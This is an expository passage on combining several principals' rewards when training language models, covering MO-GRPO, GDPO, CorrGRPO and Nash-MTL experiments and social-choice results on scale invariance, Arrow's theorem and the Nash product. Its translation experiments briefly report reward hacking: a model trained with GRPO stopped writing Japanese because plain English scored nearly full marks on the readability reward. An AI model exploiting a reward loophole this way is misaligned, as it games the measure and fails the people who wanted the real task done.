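MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them. Both rewards then have a standard deviation of 1, and each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with the advantage. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant has no effect, since both changes cancel within the group. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the advantages therefore rank the answers in the same order after any such change. They also prove that GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, lack this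 property.

They tested the methods by training three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured the accuracy of the translation and the other its readability. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the results against those of the untrained model:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
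| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Readability varied more between answers than accuracy did, so GRPO raised readability while accuracy suffered. Llama eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether, because simple English text scored nearly full marks on the readability measure. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of Llama's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

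However, a penalty for writing in the wrong language worked almost as well. It cut the share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, with win rates of 71.5% and 74.0%. Most of the gap in the Chinese test therefore came from a loophole in the readability measure. The loophole did so much damage because that measure dominated the training.

There is a more general argument for separate normalisation. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove that a small enough update raises the average of a reward if that reward's covariance with the training score is positive, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two rewards. If the training score is their plain sum, the covariance for the first reward is

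$$\sigma_1^2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

which is negative whenever $\rho$ is below $-\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, any correlation below −0.2 is enough to make the first reward fall. If we normalise each reward separately, the covariance becomes $\sigma_1(1+\rho)$, which can never be negative. So with two principals, a small update of this kind should not hurt either of them.

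The protection does not extend to three principals, because two of them can together outweigh the third. If the first principal's reward has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, its covariance with the normalised sum is proportional to 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so its return falls.

### Easy rewards and correlated rewards

*GDPO* also normalises each reward within each prompt, but mainly to preserve information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a model gives two answers, and a developer scores them on two yes-or-no criteria. GRPO gives the answers advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the better one meets one more criterion than the other or two more, because it divides by the spread. Normalising the criteria separately gives 0.71 and −0.71 for a difference of one criterion, and 1.41 and −1.41 for a difference of two. A final step rescales the advantages across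 the batch of prompts, so that they don't grow as developers add more rewards.

Rewards with equal influence on the updates can still improve at different rates. In one of *GDPO*'s experiments, a model learned mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The length reward is easier to earn. With both GRPO and GDPO, a small model achieved nearly perfect length scores within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell for a while.

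Lowering the weight on the length reward didn't help much. With a larger model, cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Making one reward conditional on another suits a developer for whom a short wrong answer is worthless. With two principals, one would get nothing until the other was satisfied.

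*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) removes the units from only the denominator of the advantage. The numerator is the same as in GRPO, the summed rewards minus their average. The denominator is the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Correlations have no units, so a reward with a large spread can no longer dominate the denominator.

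But it still dominates the numerator. For any one prompt, CorrGRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a positive number, so they push the model in the same direction, and only the relative importance of different prompts changes. In one respect, CorrGRPO is more sensitive to units than GRPO. If a developer switches all the rewards from points to tenths of a point, GRPO's advantages stay the same, while CorrGRPO's become ten times larger.

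CorrGRPO depends on the scales of the rewards, but it still outperformed GDPO, which doesn't, at coding. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards, and CorrGRPO had the best average pass rate over four benchmarks at every size. For the largest model, the averages were 47.3% with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO also beat GRPO at calling software tools, but that comparison did not include GDPO. Better benchmark scores are weak evidence for scale invariance, because these methods change several things at once.

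### Bargaining over each update

Nash-MTL, which Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the Nash product to the update itself. A principal's gradient, $g_i$, is the change to the model's parameters that raises the principal's return fastest, and its length measures how fast. If the system changes its parameters by a small step $\Delta$, principal $i$ gains approximately $g_i \cdot \Delta$. Among all steps of a given small length, Nash-MTL takes the one that maximises the product of these gains, or equivalently

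$$\sum_i \log(g_i \cdot \Delta).$$

The best step $\Delta$ is, up to its length, a weighted sum of the gradients, $\sum_i \alpha_i g_i$, with weights $\alpha_i = 1/(g_i \cdot \Delta)$. As with the product of returns, a principal whose rewards grow tenfold gets a tenth of the weight, so the step stays the same. For example, suppose two gradients are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 5. Their unweighted sum moves five times as far along the second as along the first, but Nash-MTL moves equally far along both.

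In the product of returns, however, each principal's weight $1/(V_i - d_i)$ depends on that principal's total gain over the disagreement point. Nash-MTL resets the disagreement point to the current policy at every step, so its weights depend only on what each principal gains from the next step, not on how earlier gains were shared.

It also stops as soon as no small step benefits everyone, so a system that starts at a lopsided but Pareto optimal policy stays there. Different starting points can therefore lead to different final policies for the same rewards.

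Lu and Jiang compared Nash-MTL with nine other methods of training language models with several rewards. The models solved mathematics problems and received rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Lu and Jiang recorded interference when one objective fell well below its earlier peak while another improved. With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, this happened in 19 of 30 runs, and the objective that fell was always accuracy. With Nash-MTL, accuracy fell at least ten percentage points below its peak on both Qwen2.5 models, but all three objectives improved on a newer model, Qwen3.

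With GRPO, 21 of the 30 runs showed interference. Twenty of these were on the two Qwen2.5 models, where every method, including Nash-MTL, showed interference on both. Training on several rewards at once seems to have caused much of the loss. One of the Qwen2.5 models finished at 53.5% when Lu and Jiang trained it on accuracy alone, compared with 35.9% when they used a weighted sum of all three rewards.

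In theory, each Nash-MTL step should help every objective if the steps are very small and follow exact gradients. In practice, the steps are larger and the gradient is a noisy estimate from a sample of answers. The covariance rule has a similar limit. Accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the training score was positive on almost every prompt.

### What normalising within each prompt erases

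MO-GRPO and GDPO divide each reward by a standard deviation calculated separately for every prompt. This cancels the principal's choice of unit, but also the difference between prompts that matter a great deal to the principal and prompts that hardly matter.

Suppose there are two prompts, each with two possible answers, X and Y. Principal 1 prefers X by 10 points on prompt 1 and by 0.1 on prompt 2. Principal 2 prefers Y by 1 point on both. The model starts by giving each answer half the time, so the standard deviation of each principal's reward on a prompt is half the gap between the rewards for X and Y. Normalising within the prompt divides by this standard deviation, so every gap becomes 2.

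| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1's preference for X | 10 | 0.1 |
| Principal 2's preference for Y | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised within each prompt | 2 against 2 | 2 against 2 |
| One scale per principal | 2.83 against 2 | 0.03 against 2 |
| What the model then learns | X | Y |

When we normalise within each prompt, the two signals cancel and the model learns nothing. We can instead divide all of a principal's rewards by a single number, such as the square root of the average within-prompt variance. That number is 3.54 for principal 1 and 0.5 for principal 2. The model now learns to give X on prompt 1 and Y on prompt 2, so each principal gets their preferred response on the prompt that matters more to them.

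This method is scale-invariant too. If principal 1's rewards grow a thousandfold, so does the number we divide them by. (With the raw sum, by contrast, X would then win on both prompts.)

Principal 1 gains 5 points on prompt 1 and loses 0.05 on prompt 2, compared with when the model gives each answer half the time. Principal 2 loses 0.5 on prompt 1 and gains 0.5 on prompt 2, for no net change. If the model gave Y on prompt 1 one time in a hundred, both principals would be better off than with the even split. So normalising within each prompt stops the model from making an improvement that both would accept.

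Normalising within each prompt removes not only the unit of a principal's reward but also any scaling factor that varies from prompt to prompt. Such a factor can change how the principal trades off one prompt against another. Principal 1, for example, would accept the worst result on prompt 2 in exchange for anything more than one extra percentage point of X on prompt 1. This is one principal's preference between policies, and we can learn it without comparing people.

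MO-MPO avoids the problem because it uses a single temperature for each reward across all states and limits only the average KL divergence. A reward can therefore have most of its influence in the states where the choice of action affects it most. Ecoffet and Lehman average their variances over all the states the system visits for the same reason.

Ichihara and colleagues tried something similar for translation. They estimated one mean and one standard deviation for each reward from older data and kept them fixed during training. Neither reward dominated training, and the results were only slightly worse than with separate normalisation for each prompt. They conclude that the important thing is to give each reward a reasonable scale. However, these statistics differ between datasets, which can make training unstable.

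Ichihara and colleagues' experiment on following general instructions may show a drawback of letting reward signals cancel each other. One reward came from a model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's score on the first reward from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. They regard this as the right behaviour when two important rewards conflict. I find that hard to accept without knowing whether both rewards mattered equally on every prompt. If they didn't, the model might have been able to improve on both.

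### Noise, finished objectives and deliberate ratios

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a learned reward as the true value of an answer plus noise. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their rewards is noise, and the division enlarges it to the size of a real difference.

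When Li and colleagues left out the division, the win rate of a model trained with GRPO rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These comparisons used a single reward for quality, and the division could do more damage with several principals. If principal 1's preference of 0.1 on prompt 2 were only an error in the reward model, normalising within the prompt would let that error cancel principal 2's entire preference there.

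But leaving out the division can fail badly when there are several rewards. In *GDPO*'s tests on calling software tools, GRPO without the division averaged 0% correctly formatted outputs over five runs, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO.

Noise can also be a reason to normalise. Ichihara and colleagues tested a simple choice between 50 actions, using three rewards based on the same underlying value but with very different amounts of noise. The noisiest reward had the largest spread, so it dominated under GRPO. MO-GRPO reduced its influence and learned faster. Dividing a reward by its spread helps when the reward varies mostly because of noise, but hurts when it varies because more is at stake.

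A further problem appears late in training. Suppose that seven out of eight answers already have the right format. After normalisation, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 for format, exactly as large as the +2.65 that a single correct answer gets on a hard problem where the other seven fail. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore multiply each normalised reward by a factor that shrinks as its average approaches its maximum:

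$$w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma},$$

where $w_k$ is the chosen weight, $s_k$ is how far the average has risen from the lowest possible reward (0) to the highest (1), and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the adjustment works. An objective that is 90% complete gets a tenth of its original weight when $\gamma$ is 1.

This beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, though each configuration had only one training run. The factor is scale-invariant as long as the lowest and highest possible rewards change with the units. But it no longer gives objectives equal influence, because it favours whichever has the most room left to improve. If each objective were a principal's reward, it would favour whoever is furthest from their best possible reward, even if that reward is out of reach.

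Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) deliberately keep the differences in scale between rewards. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, they train robots with rewards for completing a task and penalties for things such as excessive force. They point out that standardising each term separately would erase the terms' relative scale, so they divide all the advantages by one common number, which keeps their sum at a stable size and preserves the ratios between them. When a penalty's gradient conflicts with the task's, they remove the conflicting part of the penalty's gradient and leave the task's alone, which works because they have already decided that the task comes first.

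Most of the experiments likewise combine a designer's criteria for one product, not the wishes of separate people. Even Shelton's experiments used simulated rewards for deliveries and for passing through doors. When Munn and colleagues keep the ratio between a task reward and a penalty, they preserve a priority that the designer may have chosen deliberately, whereas nobody chose the ratio between two residents' dials. A judge can also decide whether a translation is good overall, but there is no such judge for whether a compromise between two principals is the right one.

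## What a scale-invariant rule has to give up

Each of the scale-invariant rules so far depends on something that seems irrelevant: the Nash product on where zero lies, relative utilitarianism on options that nobody would choose, and a dictatorship on who the dictator is. A theorem from social choice theory shows that a cleverer formula would not remove the problem.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved a result about rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a rule works for all possible rankings, follows any unanimous preference, and ranks each pair of options using only individuals' rankings of that pair, then one person's strict preferences always prevail.

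Arrow's rules use only the order in which each person ranks the options. Expected-utility numbers also reflect what risks people would accept, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds for such numbers if they may not be compared between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain this in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*.

The reason, which d'Aspremont and Gevers take from Sen, is that a comparison of gains needs at least three options. Principal 2's return of 0.6 from C means that C is as good as a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A. If the rule can use only the returns from A and C, rescaling can turn principal 2's 0 and 0.6 into 0 and 100, or 0 and 0.001, so the rule can rely only on the fact that principal 2 prefers C to A.

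Letting the rule compare options three at a time, using only the rewards for those three, doesn't help if there are more than three options. If two sets of rewards agree only on A and B, we can construct a third set that agrees with the first on A, B and C, and with the second on A, B and D. The rule must rank A and B the same way under all three sets, so their ranking depends only on the rewards for A and B. The same argument works for larger groups, as long as each group leaves out at least one option.

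### From policies to lists of returns

The proof for returns starts from three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a complete and transitive ranking of the policies, whatever the principals' rewards are.
- Pareto indifference: two policies tie if every principal gets the same return from both.
- Pairwise independence: the ranking of two policies depends only on the returns from those two. (This is Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash's version concerned removing options, while Arrow's concerns changing the rewards for them.)

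Together, these conditions reduce the problem to a single ranking of return vectors, as d'Aspremont and Gevers show in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002). Suppose policies P and Q give the return vectors $u$ and $v$ under one set of rewards, and policies P′ and Q′ give the same two vectors under another. Suppose also that under a third set, P and P′ both give $u$ while Q and Q′ both give $v$.

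Pairwise independence implies that P and Q rank the same way under the third set as under the first. Pareto indifference implies that, under the third set, P′ ties with P and Q′ ties with Q, so P′ and Q′ rank the same way as P and Q. Pairwise independence then implies that P′ and Q′ keep this ranking under the second set. If the two pairs overlap, a similar argument uses an extra policy. So if (0.6, 0.6) beats (1, 0) in one problem, it does so in every problem.

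One complication is that returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so no set of rewards could give A and B a return of 0 and an even mixture of them a return of 1. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* describes a version of the result that allows for this linearity. Philippe Mongin adapted Harsanyi's theorem in 1994 to cover every set of expected-utility functions, with a matching independence condition. Ruling out interpersonal comparisons in that setting also leads to a dictator.

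### Why one principal ends up dictating

Two more conditions make the proof short. Monotonicity requires that a return vector rank higher than another if it is better for every principal. Continuity requires that sufficiently small changes in the returns leave a strict ranking unchanged.

Suppose first that every origin is free, so adding a constant to one principal's returns never affects the ranking. Whether moving from one return vector to another is an improvement then depends only on the change in each return, $(g_1, g_2)$. Call a change acceptable if it leaves the group no worse off.

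1. Two acceptable changes add up to an acceptable change, because we can make one after the other.
2. Half of an acceptable change is acceptable. If it made the group worse off, making it twice would too, but that is the whole change. By similar reasoning and continuity, any positive multiple of an acceptable change is acceptable.
3. The acceptable changes therefore form a convex wedge with its tip at zero.
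4. Because the ranking is complete, every change or its reverse is acceptable, so the wedge covers at least half the plane. It cannot cover more than half without covering everything, and it leaves out changes that hurt everyone.

The wedge is therefore half the plane, bounded by the line $w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 = 0$. The weighted sum $w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2$ gives the ranking. Monotonicity ensures that neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. With more principals, a flat surface replaces the line.

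Scale invariance also requires the ranking to stay the same when either principal's rewards are multiplied by a positive factor. In a weighted sum, multiplying a principal's rewards has the same effect as multiplying that principal's weight. If both weights are positive, some factor will therefore reverse the ranking of two return vectors on which the principals disagree. This cannot happen under a scale-invariant rule, so only one weight can be positive, and the rule maximises that principal's return alone.

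In the three-action example, the group must choose A if principal 1 dictates and B if principal 2 does. Continuity also prevents the other principal from breaking the dictator's ties. Without continuity, the principals could form a hierarchy in which the second decides whenever the first is indifferent, the third whenever the first two are, and so on.

Giving up continuity doesn't make equal treatment possible. Suppose exchanging the principals' returns makes no difference to the group, so that (0, 1) ties with (1, 0). Moving from (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives principal 1 a gain and principal 2 a loss. By changing each principal's units and origin, we can turn this into any other gain for principal 1 and loss for principal 2, from any starting point. The group must therefore be indifferent to all such trades and their reverses. But one such trade leads from (0, 0) to (2, −1), and a reverse trade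 leads from there to (1, 1). The group must then be indifferent between (0, 0) and (1, 1), although both principals prefer (1, 1).

### What a fixed zero makes possible

Suppose instead that the zeros are fixed, only the scales are free, and all returns are positive. Taking logarithms again turns a change of scale into a change of origin, so the first proof applies to the logarithms and gives

$$w_1 \log V_1 + w_2 \log V_2.$$

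This ranks policies the same way as the weighted product $V_1^{w_1} \times V_2^{w_2}$. If the rule treats the principals equally, the weights are equal and we get the Nash product.

The second proof no longer applies, because it would require multiplying a logarithm by a constant, which means raising a return to a power. Squaring principal 2's returns, for example, would turn the 0.6 for C into 0.36 and change which lotteries principal 2 would accept.

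The restriction to positive returns is essential. Suppose returns can also be negative and swapping the two principals' returns makes no difference, so (1, −1) ties with (−1, 1). If principal 1's rewards are doubled and principal 2's are halved, scale invariance requires (2, −0.5) to tie with (−2, 0.5). But (2, −0.5) is better for both principals than (1, −1), and (−2, 0.5) is worse for both than (−1, 1), so they cannot tie. If the rule must also be continuous, one principal must dictate, according to a 1997 theorem by Tsui and Weymark cited in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024).

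So the Nash product's trouble with losses is not only due to multiplication. Nebel finds the same limit with experiences that can follow one another, where each person's value for a sequence is the sum of its parts. This gives everyone a natural zero without comparing values between people. Under an independence condition weaker than Arrow's, some rules then have no dictator and never ignore a gain that leaves nobody worse off, but none of these rules treats everyone equally.

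### Must a group follow expected-utility theory?

Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum from premises about lotteries, including the premise that the group itself follows expected-utility theory. The Nash product violates that premise. Suppose A gives one principal a reward of 1 and the other 0, and B does the reverse. With rewards measured from zero, the Nash product is 0 for both A and B, but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a fair coin toss between them. Under expected-utility theory, a group that ranks A and B equally must rank the toss equally too.

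Ranking options by the product of the principals' expected rewards violates the independence condition of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, cannot change how they rank. Suppose A gives two principals rewards of (1, 0) and B gives them (0, 1), so both options score 0. Mixing A equally with B produces a coin toss between them, while mixing B equally with B leaves B unchanged. Since A and B tie, independence requires the coin toss to tie with B, but the coin toss scores 0.25. The same violation occurs when no reward is zero, since (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both score 0.09 and a coin toss between them scores 0.25.

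Relative utilitarianism combines scale invariance with Harsanyi's premises by letting its weights change with the rewards, but it gives up pairwise independence. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if the ranking depends only on the return vectors, Harsanyi's premises lead to the same weights for every set of rewards. With fixed weights, only a dictatorship is scale-invariant.

Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group should sometimes prefer to toss a coin. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a coin toss seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them. Ben-Porath and colleagues added a plan to this example in 1997 in which both people win or both lose. The table applies three objectives to the extended example.

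| Plan | Returns if heads | Returns if tails | Sum of expected returns | Geometric mean of expected returns | Expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 always wins | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin picks a winner | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both win or both lose | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many people would rank the third plan first and the first plan last, but the sum scores all three equally. The geometric mean of expected returns, which ranks policies as the Nash product does, rewards equal chances before the toss, while the expected geometric mean rewards equal outcomes after it. Each gives only part of the intuitive ranking. Their average gives the full ranking, with scores of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 for the three plans. Ben-Porath and colleagues likewise suggest averaging a measure of fairness before the toss with one of fairness after it.

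Harsanyi defends his view by arguing that we should evaluate a group's options as if we did not know which member we would turn out to be. Someone in that position has a 50% chance of winning under either of the first two plans, so the coin is no better. However, this assumes that winning is worth the same to both principals. If their rewards have no common unit, that person cannot calculate an expected utility.

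A more troublesome argument for expected utility concerns what happens after the toss. Suppose the coin selects A. The product for A is 0, so a system that applies the product rule again would toss again, even if each new toss reduced both principals' returns by 1%. After 100 extra tosses, each principal's expected return would be only about 0.18 instead of 0.5. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that expected-utility theory has a great advantage when new information arrives between successive decisions.

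The system can avoid endless tossing by choosing a whole policy at the start and carrying it out, but it must then sometimes take an action that its rule would reject if applied afresh. That would be strange for a single agent acting on its own values. It seems less strange for an agreement between principals, who accepted the toss knowing that one of them would lose. D'Aspremont and Gevers draw a related distinction between political decisions and an ethical observer's judgements. When new information leads the parties to revise a political compromise, we don't expect the new compromise to follow very rationally from the old one, but an observer's judgements should be more consistent.

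### Rewards measured on different kinds of scale

The product also requires every principal's reward to have a meaningful zero. Suppose principal 1's returns are positive and have such a zero, but principal 2's reward comes from comparisons that determine neither its zero nor its unit. The first proof then gives $w_1 \log V_1 + w_2 V_2$. If both weights are positive, multiplying principal 2's rewards by a large enough factor can again reverse the ranking, so the rule must ignore one of the two principals. With ten principals, if one reward lacks a meaningful zero, the rule must ignore either that principal or the other nine.

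Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a more general theorem about groups whose members use different kinds of scale. Suppose three engineers measure a system's results in dollars, so we can compare their numbers with each other, while two reviewers can only rank the results. We cannot compare the engineers' numbers with the reviewers' rankings. If returns can take any value, positive or negative, and the rule meets the earlier conditions, including continuity, then either the engineers alone or the reviewers alone determine the rule's ranking. The theorem covers ordinal scales, scales with a free zero and unit, and scales with a fixed zero, with various degrees of comparison within each subgroup.

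Hedden and Nebel's proof starts with cases in which all the members of a group have the same return, so each group acts like a single principal. On every scale their theorem covers, we can multiply one group's returns by a positive factor without changing the other group's. It then follows from Tsui and Weymark's theorem that one group is the dictator. Monotonicity and continuity extend the result to cases in which returns differ within a group.

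Hedden and Nebel are mainly interested in concepts with several dimensions. For example, someone might hold that welfare consists of pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences and the contemplation of beauty. Perhaps only pleasure has a meaningful zero, and beauty can only be ranked. By the theorem, just one of the three would determine overall welfare. Hedden and Nebel don't believe this conclusion, so they look for a mistaken premise.

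### The ways out and their costs

Each of the familiar rules gives up at least one of the properties in the table.

| Rule | Scale invariance | Origin invariance | Pairwise independence | Equal treatment | Expected utility for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product, fixed zero | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product, named disagreement policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
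| Relative utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Specifying a disagreement policy makes the Nash product affine-invariant, but the ranking of two other policies then also depends on the returns under the disagreement policy. In the three-action example, lowering principal 2's return under the disagreement policy from 0 to −1 made a mixture of A and C rank above C, although no principal's returns under either policy had changed.

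This is easy to defend when the disagreement policy is what would happen without a deal. Relative utilitarianism is harder to defend because its ranking can depend on an action like D, which nobody would choose. D'Aspremont and Gevers accept that a voting procedure can produce comparisons between people in this way, but they doubt that the resulting ranking is a good measure of what is best for society.

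A developer might object that a system has only one set of rewards, so it doesn't matter what the rule would do with others. Hedden and Nebel answer a similar objection from philosophers who reject the unrestricted domain. Even a single set of rewards can be written in infinitely many ways, one for each choice of units and zeros. The theorem still holds if the options are varied enough and the rule always ranks any two return vectors the same way.

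The triangle in the three-action example is varied enough, because any three return vectors fit inside it if we shrink them, and a change of units and zeros can restore their size. The developer must therefore let the ranking depend on something besides the two return vectors, such as a disagreement policy or the range of each principal's returns.

Giving up continuity allows more rules, but not attractive ones. If returns can be negative, a scale-invariant rule must rank (1000, −0.001) and (0.001, −1000) the same way against (0, 0). Hedden and Nebel show that both must be better than (0, 0) or both must be worse, provided the rule counts any change that benefits one principal and harms none as an improvement. So either a tiny gain for principal 1 justifies a huge loss for principal 2, or a tiny loss for principal 2 rules out a huge gain for principal 1.

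We could also stop requiring a complete and transitive ranking. A rule that ranks one policy above another only when no principal objects is incomplete, and would leave A, B and C unranked. Majority rule isn't always transitive, because its rankings can form cycles. Hedden and Nebel consider choosing a winner without ranking the rest, which is all a system needs to act. They think this is enough for some purposes but suspect that a similar impossibility theorem applies.

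Random dictatorship is one way to pick a policy without a ranking. It extends the earlier coin-toss rule to any number of principals. The system draws one principal uniformly at random and follows that principal's favourite policy. Principals have no reason to lie, because their report matters only if the system draws them, and then telling the truth gets them the policy they most want.

The rule's drawback is that it ignores compromises. In the three-action example, both principals therefore expect only 0.5 instead of the 0.6 they would get from C. Even if C gave them 0.99, the system would never choose it. With ten principals who each like only their own favourite, everyone would expect 0.1.

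Random dictatorship may be more useful as a disagreement point. When gains are measured from (0.5, 0.5), the Nash product selects C. Adding D or a duplicate of B does not move this point, because D is nobody's favourite and the duplicate gives the same returns as B. A new option could still move it by becoming someone's favourite. If a principal has several favourites that others value differently, the rule also needs a way to break the tie.

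The remaining option is to allow some comparison between principals, and the kind of comparison largely determines the rule. D'Aspremont and Gevers keep pairwise independence and equal treatment, and require that a gain for one principal count as an improvement whenever nobody loses. If only gains can be compared between principals, the plain sum is the only rule that meets these conditions. If only levels can be compared, a few further conditions lead to leximin, a version of max-min that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off principals.

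Hedden and Nebel find comparisons of welfare between people more plausible than comparisons between knowledge and pleasure, because welfare is the same kind of thing in each person. They avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting its invariance condition, which treats a real change in how much someone has of something as if it were only a change of units.

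## When the size of a reward carries information

Suppose principal 2's rewards for A, B and C in the three-action example rise from 0, 1 and 0.6 to 0, 100 and 60. Principal 2 may have switched to a smaller unit, or 100 times as much may now be at stake. The numbers are the same either way, so a scale-invariant rule must select the same policy as before in both cases. The main objection to such rules is that they ignore this possible change in stakes, which is why Hedden and Nebel reject the invariance condition.

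Nebel (2023) observes in *Ethics without numbers* that one person's preference for keeping a job seems stronger than another's preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream. In the three-action example with these stakes, A gives principal 1 chocolate but principal 2 loses a job, while B gives principal 1 vanilla and principal 2 keeps the job. C is a compromise that each principal finds as good as a 60% chance of getting their way. The Nash product, relative utilitarianism and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution all select C. Nearly everyone would choose B, because C makes principal 2 accept something as bad as a 40% chance of losing the job so that principal 1 can have something as good as a 60% chance of chocolate.

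The case is so stark partly because it is so narrow. Suppose the same policy repeatedly chooses between saving one principal's job and giving the other chocolate ice cream, with the principals swapping roles half the time. Each rates a job at 100 and chocolate at 1. Always saving the job gives each principal an average return of 50, while always supplying the chocolate gives each 0.5. Both prefer the first policy, so nobody has to compare one person's stakes with the other's. The objection still applies when one principal has more at stake across everything the policy decides.

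### A change of unit or a change of stakes

Amartya Sen noted in 1977 that if everyone's welfare numbers double, either everyone is better off or the unit has halved, and that the usual invariance conditions treat the two alike. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) illustrates this with two people, whose welfare we can take to be their life expectancy. Its rule for choosing between two policies selects the one with the higher total if each person's life expectancy is at least 25 years under both policies. Otherwise, it selects the one with the higher minimum.

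| Situation | Policy X | Policy Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in years | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | X |
| Lives half as long, in years | 20 and 35 | 25 and 25 | Y |
| The same short lives, in half-years | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | Y |

The top and bottom rows contain the same numbers, but the rule selects different policies because the minimum is now 50 half-years. This violates pairwise independence, which requires the same ranking whenever the numbers are the same. Yet the rule's choice changes only because people's lives are actually shorter.

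Morreau and Weymark pair every utility function with a scale, which specifies the permitted numbers and what they mean. Pareto indifference and independence apply only between cases that use the same scale. Invariance applies only when the numbers and the scale change together. A developer who switches from measuring lifespans in years to half-years must get the same policy, but may get a different one after learning that lifespans have halved.

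This makes the impossibility theorem in the previous section much less restrictive. Morreau and Weymark show that, for one set of scales, we may choose any ranking that meets the other conditions. Invariance then only determines how to rewrite that ranking in other units. But somebody has to know what the numbers mean, which is easy when they measure years and hard when they come from a reward fitted to someone's clicks. Nebel similarly objects that a marking rubric can fix the meaning of a grade, but it is less clear what would fix the meaning of a number for well-being.

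Nebel's own framework drops the numbers. How good something is for a person is no more a number than a person's height is. Switching from centimetres to inches leaves a height unchanged, whereas doubling the height is a real change, and the same goes for well-being. We can then choose a fixed amount of improvement $\kappa_i$ for each principal and compare two policies by adding up

$$\sum_i \frac{\text{principal } i\text{'s gain}}{\kappa_i}.$$

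This rule depends on the stakes but not on the units of reward. If principal 2 starts counting in hundredths of a point, the gain and $\kappa_2$ both grow a hundredfold, so their ratio stays the same. If the stakes grow, the gain grows while $\kappa_2$ stays fixed, so the ratio changes.

However, the $\kappa_i$ are still weights, and the choice depends on them. In the original three-action example, the rule selects C when both are 1, but lowering $\kappa_2$ to 0.6 makes it select B, by 1.67 to 1.6. Nebel compares such constants to the half-life in a law of radioactive decay, which has a definite length even though time has no natural unit. Ethics might contain such constants, but a developer has no source for their numerical values.

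### When nobody can tell which it is

Nebel also considers the best argument for invariance, which is that if no evidence could distinguish larger stakes from a smaller unit, a rule that treats them differently makes the right ranking unknowable. Nebel replies that the right ranking may be unknowable in some cases, and that the rankings on which everyone agrees still hold. We might also infer the stakes from a confident judgement that the job should win.

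The first reply is little help to a developer, whose system has to select some policy. Reasoning backwards from clear cases is more useful, because if people agree about a few of them, those cases can narrow down the exchange rate for the unclear ones.

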